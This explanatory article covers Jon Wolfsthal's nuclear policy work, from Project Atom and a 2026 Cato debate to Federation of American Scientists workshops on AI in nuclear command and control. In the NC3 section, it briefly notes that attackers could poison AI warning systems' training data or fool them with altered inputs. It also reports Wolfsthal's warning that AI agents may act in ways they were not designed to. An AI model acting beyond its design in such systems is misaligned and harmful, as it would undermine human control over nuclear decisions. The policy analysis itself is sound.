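Before Trump met Vladimir Putin in July 2018, Global Zero's *Urgent Steps Recommended to Reduce Nuclear Risks at July 16 Trump-Putin Summit* called on the United States and Russia to take land-based missiles off alert in phases and put short-range nuclear weapons into central storage, with inspections. It proposed that future talks also cover missile defence and precision conventional weapons. Wolfsthal separately urged Trump to extend New START at once. Trump did not extend it, but Biden later did. The two governments took up none of the other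 measures.

Wolfsthal also led Global Zero's American Nuclear Policy Initiative, a group of former officials and outside experts who reviewed the Trump administration's record. In 2020 the group published *Blundering Toward Nuclear Chaos*, which he edited. The report argued that the administration had made nuclear dangers worse, in part by abandoning agreements with Iran and Russia without securing anything better.

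### Russia and China at the same time

By 2023 the argument in Washington had moved from what the arsenal cost to whether it was big enough. China had about 400 nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon thought it might have 1,500 by 2035. *Project Atom 2023* (Williams, Hartigan and MacKenzie, 2023) contains five competing strategies for deterring Russia and China together. Wolfsthal wrote one, and Franklin Miller, who had handled defence policy on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, wrote another.

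Wolfsthal and Miller both started from the principle that to deter a government you must be able to destroy what it values. Wolfsthal doubted that Russian or Chinese leaders valued their nuclear weapons more than their hold on power or their economies. If they don't, the United States doesn't need to target every new Chinese missile, and a larger Chinese arsenal doesn't by itself call for a larger American one. Miller's list of what those leaders value included the leaders themselves, their security services, their military forces and their war industry. He wanted the United States to be able to strike all of these in both countries at once, in case the two joined forces as Hitler and Stalin had.

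Miller therefore wanted more weapons in the field as soon as New START's limits ended:

- two or three warheads on each Minuteman, up from one
- as many as eight on each submarine missile
- four missile tubes back in service on every submarine
- later, more than the planned 12 submarines and 120 bombers

He also wanted a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, to give presidents another way to respond to a limited nuclear attack in Asia. He did not want to match Russia and China warhead for warhead, but he said "simple logic and arithmetic" showed the existing force was too small. His discussion of how much is enough doesn't give a number of targets, so readers can't check his arithmetic.

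Wolfsthal saw no sign of a nuclear alliance between Moscow and Beijing and said that credible evidence of one could change the calculation. But Russia could take advantage of an American war with China without an alliance, a possibility that Oriana Skylar Mastro raised in her chapter even though she, too, opposed a build-up. Wolfsthal's reasoning about the alliance does not cover that case, though his reasoning about what leaders value still applies.

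Much of his chapter was about extended deterrence and how to reassure allies. He argued that allies who worry Washington won't come to their aid doubt its will, and that new weapons don't change that. He called the proposed cruise missile "shiny object reassurance" and suggested asking allies to help pay for it, as a test of how much they wanted it. The test is a little unfair, since an ally might value the missile and still prefer that someone else pay. Despite his criticism, Congress ordered the missile in the defence act for 2024.

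Wolfsthal considered the existing modernisation programme more than adequate and, like the other contributors, did not call for cuts that Russia and China would not match. If money ran short, he would shrink the ICBM force first, perhaps to 300 missiles with one or two warheads each. An enemy knows where the silos are, so in a crisis a president might feel pressure to fire the missiles before they were destroyed. Submarines are hard to find, so there is less pressure to fire their missiles early. He also wanted the government to hire more people who could read Chinese and understand how Beijing makes decisions, which would cost very little by comparison.

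### "Capability times credibility"

On 24 June 2026, after New START had expired, Wolfsthal, by then a fellow at Pax Sapiens, returned to the subject at a Cato Institute conference on nuclear proliferation. The moderator, Benjamin Giltner, said the United States had about 3,700 warheads, 1,770 of them deployed, and asked how many were enough.

Wolfsthal replied that deterrence equals capability times credibility, so if either is zero, there is no deterrence. He thought the Trump administration had brought American credibility close to zero with both allies and adversaries, and that even doubling the number of weapons would therefore make no difference.

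Under the formula, though, doubling the number of warheads doubles the score unless credibility is exactly zero. Suppose capability is the number of deployed warheads, and credibility is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the United States would keep its promise. At a credibility of 0.01, the 1,770 deployed warheads give a score of 17.7, and deploying all 3,700 would raise it to 37.

A better argument for his conclusion is that credibility can increase far more than the number of deployed warheads can. Deploying the whole stockpile would slightly more than double the score, while raising credibility from 0.01 to 0.5 with the present force would multiply it by 50, to 885. But these scores have no units, and nobody can measure credibility to two decimal places. The 2,000th warhead is also unlikely to frighten anyone as much as the first. Wolfsthal made this point himself when he said that nobody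 doubts America's physical ability to destroy Russia or China.

The formula is also hard to reconcile with his other remarks. If credibility were near zero, deterrence would be too, yet he said the United States had plenty of weapons to deter an attack. He may have meant that the promise to defend allies had lost its credibility while the threat to avenge an attack on America had not. In that case the formula needs a separate credibility value for each. It works as a rule of thumb, since weapons cannot deter anyone who doesn't believe you would use them.

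Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT who had worked for the Joint Staff, described how capability raises credibility, a link that the formula leaves out. The two therefore can't be treated as separate numbers. The old doubt about extended deterrence is whether an American president would risk American cities to save an ally's. Damage limitation, the aim of destroying enemy nuclear forces so that fewer weapons can reach the United States and its allies, reduces that risk. A president who expects to lose fewer cities is more likely to keep the promise to defend an ally, and both allies and enemies know this.

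Long acknowledged the danger that an enemy who fears losing its weapons may fire them early. He wanted what he called "optimum instability", meaning enough fear to stop an enemy from starting a crisis, but not so much that it shoots first once a crisis has begun. He thought such a point existed in theory but was very hard to find in practice, and he left open whether the United States had found it.

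Wolfsthal counted damage limitation among the three long-standing purposes of American nuclear weapons, alongside deterrence and reassuring allies, and granted that adversaries care about it. But he said the existing arsenal was already enough to target either Russia's nuclear forces or China's. More weapons might be needed only to target both at once, and he saw nothing between the two countries that amounted to a "joint suicide pact".

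He also expected China to respond to an American build-up. If damage limitation means being able to destroy China's weapons, every missile China adds requires more American ones, which give China a reason to add more. He made the same objection to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which he thought would persuade Beijing to keep its production lines running. Long was less troubled because he thought some unease among adversaries was good for deterrence.

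Wolfsthal's priorities were the submarines and bombers already on order, then conventional munitions. He said the recent war with Iran had shown that the United States lacked the missiles and interceptors to fight even a small war and still meet its commitments in Europe and Asia. An ally under conventional attack would need these munitions long before anyone thought about nuclear weapons. Long answered that nuclear forces take only 10 or 12 percent of defence spending, so large savings would have to come from the conventional budget. That is true, but Wolfsthal was talking about how to spend additional money.

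The two held similar views on new submarines. Long said the shipyards were already building them about as fast as they could, so most of the spending on a larger force would come more than a decade from now. Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, as Miller had proposed, would be quicker and would need no new shipyards. Wolfsthal had suggested putting more warheads on fewer Minuteman missiles to allow more time for Sentinel, though only to keep the total about the same. His objection to raising the total this way therefore depends mainly on whether he is right about how China would react, not on money or factory space.

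## Work on AI and nuclear command at the Federation of American Scientists

Between Project Atom and the Cato conference, Wolfsthal spent about two years at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. He joined in October 2023 as director of global risk. His new post covered nuclear policy and other emerging threats, according to *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*. It also included the Nuclear Information Project, which publishes widely used estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. By March 2025, when the biosecurity specialist Yong-Bee Lim joined as associate director, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) listed AI and national security among the programme's core subjects.

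Much of the AI work came through a project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI and other technologies, which paid for the project and was a partner in its events. On 27 February 2025 the two groups held a one-day unclassified workshop for 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published the results that June in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). A roundtable of more than 60 people on 10 February 2026 led to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which FAS published in March.

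Wolfsthal wrote two background papers in the first report, one with Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy specialist at FAS. The report's findings and recommendations are those of FAS. FAS did not list him as an author of the second report but thanked him in it as the programme's former director.

### From a sensor to the president

NC3, or nuclear command, control and communications, is the set of people, sensors, links and procedures that a country uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. In their paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Wolfsthal and Stephenson say the American system comprises more than 250 separate programmes. The system must ensure that the weapons are always available if the president orders their use, and that nobody can ever use them otherwise. A tool that helps with one of these goals can undermine the other. For example, faster warning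 makes retaliation more certain but may leave less time to discover that the warning was false.

If a missile were launched from a silo in Russia, infrared sensors would detect the heat of its engine, and radars would later track it. Computers already do much of the assessment of this data. Austin Long, who debated Wolfsthal at Cato, wrote in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists that AI could speed up the assessment by comparing the readings with records of earlier launches. It could also quickly add intelligence on how ready the other side's nuclear forces were, or where its submarines were patrolling.

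The obvious failure here is a false alarm. Wolfsthal and Stephenson warned that AI systems often do badly when real conditions differ from their training data, and that an attacker can corrupt that data or fool the systems with altered inputs. There are many records of missile tests to train on, but none of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, because there has never been one. In Long's view, the risk of an AI false alarm was probably modest compared with the risk in the existing system. That is more plausible for heat and radar readings than for intelligence on readiness, since armed forces raise their readiness for many reasons besides an attack.

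Officers then have to judge whether the alarm is real. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote the June 2025 report's paper on this step. His example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly decided it was a false alarm. Aguirre argued that few people would do the same, because people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. He expected time pressure to make it worse. He also noted that people who distrust AI may ignore a useful warning. Petrov's case doesn't show how common either mistake is. The evidence for automation bias comes mostly from other fields, and nobody can test it in a real nuclear crisis.

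If the officers believe the alarm, it goes to the president. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents, so there may be only minutes left to choose. American presidents have a binder of reference material for this, the "Black Book". Long imagined replacing it step by step:

- the same pages on a tablet
- links to databases
- software that works out what the president is looking for but doesn't know how to ask for
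- software that recommends a course of action, with pros and cons

He thought each step could be reasonable, but that each probably added risk. The trouble is that there is no obvious place to stop.

Some people at the 2025 workshop hoped AI would give the president more time by speeding up the analysis. Others worried that getting answers sooner would pressure leaders to act sooner. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out other ways to gain time, including changes in doctrine. Wolfsthal had long favoured one of them, taking missiles off alert.

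Once the president decides, the order travels to the forces by landline or radio. If an attack had damaged the network, AI could find a working route. Long considered this a low-risk use. He was much more worried about software that could redesign an attack while it was under way, for example by assigning a new missile to a target after the first one failed.

### "Nobody really knows what AI is"

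According to PC Gamer, Wolfsthal told Wired in 2025 that a couple of major problems hampered the debate, the first being that "nobody really knows what AI is". Taken literally, this is too strong, since he and Stephenson had already offered a workable definition. They wrote that AI in NC3 generally means software that learns from data rather than following rules written by people. They also distinguished predictive AI, which might spot a missile launcher in a satellite image, from generative AI, such as a chatbot.

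Whether the United States already uses AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) depends on what counts as AI. FAS said the country already used older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data, but nobody outside government could tell whether it used generative AI anywhere in NC3.

He also told Politico that there was "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" in the Pentagon on whether and how to bring AI into NC3, according to Futurism. Much of NC3 is secret, so such guidance could exist without being public. Some general principles did exist. In 2021 a national commission on AI said existing policy was that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2025 added that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

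Wolfsthal's point seems to have been that neither of these would help an official decide whether to approve a new warning tool. In January 2026 the Defense Department issued an AI strategy meant to speed up adoption across the military. Two months later the Federation of American Scientists was still urging the government to define narrow roles for AI tools that support nuclear decisions.

In the paper he wrote alone for the Federation of American Scientists, Wolfsthal argued that experts' opinions on AI in NC3 mostly follow their "theological" views on nuclear weapons, but that they agree more when they discuss particular uses. Someone who dislikes automation in principle, for example, may be happy for software to predict when a part will fail. He therefore suggested that outside experts stop trying to grade every component of NC3 and start with the uses that nearly all informed people would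 reject.

His clearest example was the authority to launch. The United States, Britain, France and China had all said that humans must stay in control, and he saw signs that Russian officials thought much the same. He was also concerned about smaller choices, such as the wording and look of an alert. A green box reading "missile fueling identified" conveys much less urgency than a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", though both might describe the same event. He asked how a president should weigh advice from a very capable AI system against advice from senior officials, many of whom Congress has confirmed.

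This is a sensible place to start, but governments agree most easily to avoid things that few of them want to do anyway. In one of Wolfsthal's harder examples, China could combine underwater drones with AI models of the ocean to hunt American submarines. He assumed the United States was researching similar methods. Both sides can see that this is destabilising, but he found it hard to imagine a president asking the Navy to stop improving its ability to find Russian or Chinese submarines.

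He had the same worry about a "splendid strike", in which the United States would destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force with conventional weapons and use missile defences against whatever survived. Mobile missiles make this very difficult, but better AI targeting could make it look easier. A ban on AI launch authority would not prevent such an attack, because a human could still make every decision.

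Wolfsthal described AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, as still rudimentary, though they no longer are. In the same paper, he warned that risks from agents acting in ways they weren't designed to might be closer than they appeared.

### Would a leader hand over the decision?

Many officials think the worry about AI launching nuclear weapons comes entirely from films. The journalist Joshua Keating told Lawfare that people at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory assured him they were not building Skynet, the murderous computer in *The Terminator*. A senior administration official told Politico that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons. There is good reason to believe them, since a president who let software order a launch would give up the most consequential power of the office.

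The Soviet Union, by contrast, built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that would enable a launch without further action by the leadership once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met. Long attributed this to the lack of a clear line of succession and to distrust between civilian leaders and the military. Another ruler who feared a surprise attack and was unwilling to name a successor might also prefer an automated system. The idea has American supporters too. Wolfsthal and Stephenson cited a 2024 article titled "America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever", which uses the Soviet system's nickname.

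A machine could help start a war without having launch authority, which an American president probably wouldn't give it. Software could misread a sensor, officers could pass on the result as nearly certain, and a president with ten minutes left could order a launch. A human would still have made the decision, as all the official pledges require. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what it means.

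Existing software and human advisers can also mislead presidents, and some people at the 2025 workshop thought AI might correct for human bias. These are fair objections to excluding AI from NC3 entirely, but they don't fix the weakness in the officials' argument, which is that it covers only the final decision. There is little public evidence on whether AI would make the earlier steps more or less reliable than they are now.

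### What FAS recommended

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists called for explicit guidelines and ways to measure the risk of any proposed use of AI in NC3. It recommended keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It also said that officials should check whether a simpler change would do the same job with less risk before adopting an AI tool. Its other recommendations included talks with other nuclear powers and training to maintain human skills.

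The workshop's rough ranking of risks is weakest on early warning. Participants plausibly considered maintenance low-risk and decision support high-risk, but they also put early warning among the lower-stakes uses, at least where it relied on older kinds of AI. The Soviet early-warning system that nearly fooled Petrov was much older than any of these.

The 2026 roundtable produced a fuller list of eight uses. The assessments below come from the participants, from FAS and from Long's paper.

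| Use | What AI might do | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions and ageing warheads | Participants: less risky |
| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data, warn of launches | Long: modest risk of false alarms |
| Decision-making | Advise the president or commanders | Participants: potentially extreme risk |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans | Long: less risky |
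| Communications | Route messages around damage | Long: lower risk |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict equipment failures | FAS: suitable for early trials |
| Force management | Help with logistics and training | Long: modest or negligible risk |
| Force direction | Help carry out launch orders | Long: risky if AI can redesign an attack |

Participants in the roundtable also discussed how far the history of nuclear weapons can guide AI policy. They saw similarities in the scale of investment and the danger of an arms race. But governments built the bomb and kept control of it, whereas private companies are building AI.

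Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment described a more technical difference between nuclear weapons and AI in his paper for the Federation of American Scientists. A nuclear weapon needs particular forms of uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA can estimate roughly how much is enough for a bomb, so Wolfsthal's team at Yongbyon could guard against one by counting fuel rods. Some people want to control computing power in the same way, but no fixed amount of it makes an AI system dangerous, because data, training methods and design matter too. Panda also doubted that AI would have a single "Hiroshima moment". A major breakthrough might go unrecognised for some time.

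FAS then offered the government five options for discussion:

- set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions
- build a testing regime specifically for nuclear uses
- start with lower-risk uses, and stop them from spreading into riskier ones
- set up regular exchanges between the government, AI developers and nuclear specialists
- build international norms gradually

The third looks especially useful. Wolfsthal and Stephenson had warned that AI might enter core NC3 systems by default because ordinary computing was coming to depend on it. To address this, FAS proposed requiring a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a tool introduced for a support task could move into a more sensitive one. It also wanted evaluators to test the operator and the software together, since even a good model can lead its user to a bad decision.

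International limits would be harder to enforce. A declaration by Nobel laureates called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as reckless and how to check for it. New START inspectors could count warheads, but a government is unlikely to let a rival examine its command software and could change the code after the inspectors left. Long called agreements on human control the "lowest-hanging fruit" and expected verification to need much more work.

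### The Doomsday Clock and the State Department's board

Wolfsthal already belonged to the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists when he joined FAS, and he was still a member in June 2026. The board sets the Doomsday Clock each year, using the time left to midnight to show how close it judges humanity to be to catastrophe. In January 2026 it moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been.

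The board considers AI along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. It doesn't use a formula, so nobody can work out how much of the four-second change was due to AI. A group of experts uses the clock to express alarm, and it doesn't help compare an AI warning system with an AI maintenance tool, the kind of distinction Wolfsthal had asked for at FAS.

From 2022 until May 2025 he also served on the International Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who advise the State Department on arms control and related subjects. For more than a year and a half of that time, he was running a programme at FAS that tried to influence the government.

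### From FAS to Pax Sapiens

Wolfsthal had left FAS by March 2026, although several biographies still list him as its director of global risk. Lim now leads the AI project, which FAS planned to finish with a summit in May 2026.

The Cato Institute introduced Wolfsthal that June as a fellow for US nuclear policy at Pax Sapiens, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Its co-founders, Marcel Arsenault and Cynda Collins Arsenault, also set up the One Earth Future and Secure World foundations. Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks, moved from One Earth Future to Pax Sapiens in June 2024. In May 2025 Pax Sapiens joined other donors in a new consortium to fund nuclear risk reduction, according to Open Nuclear Network's *News and Events*. Wolfsthal also writes a Substack newsletter, thinkingnuclear.
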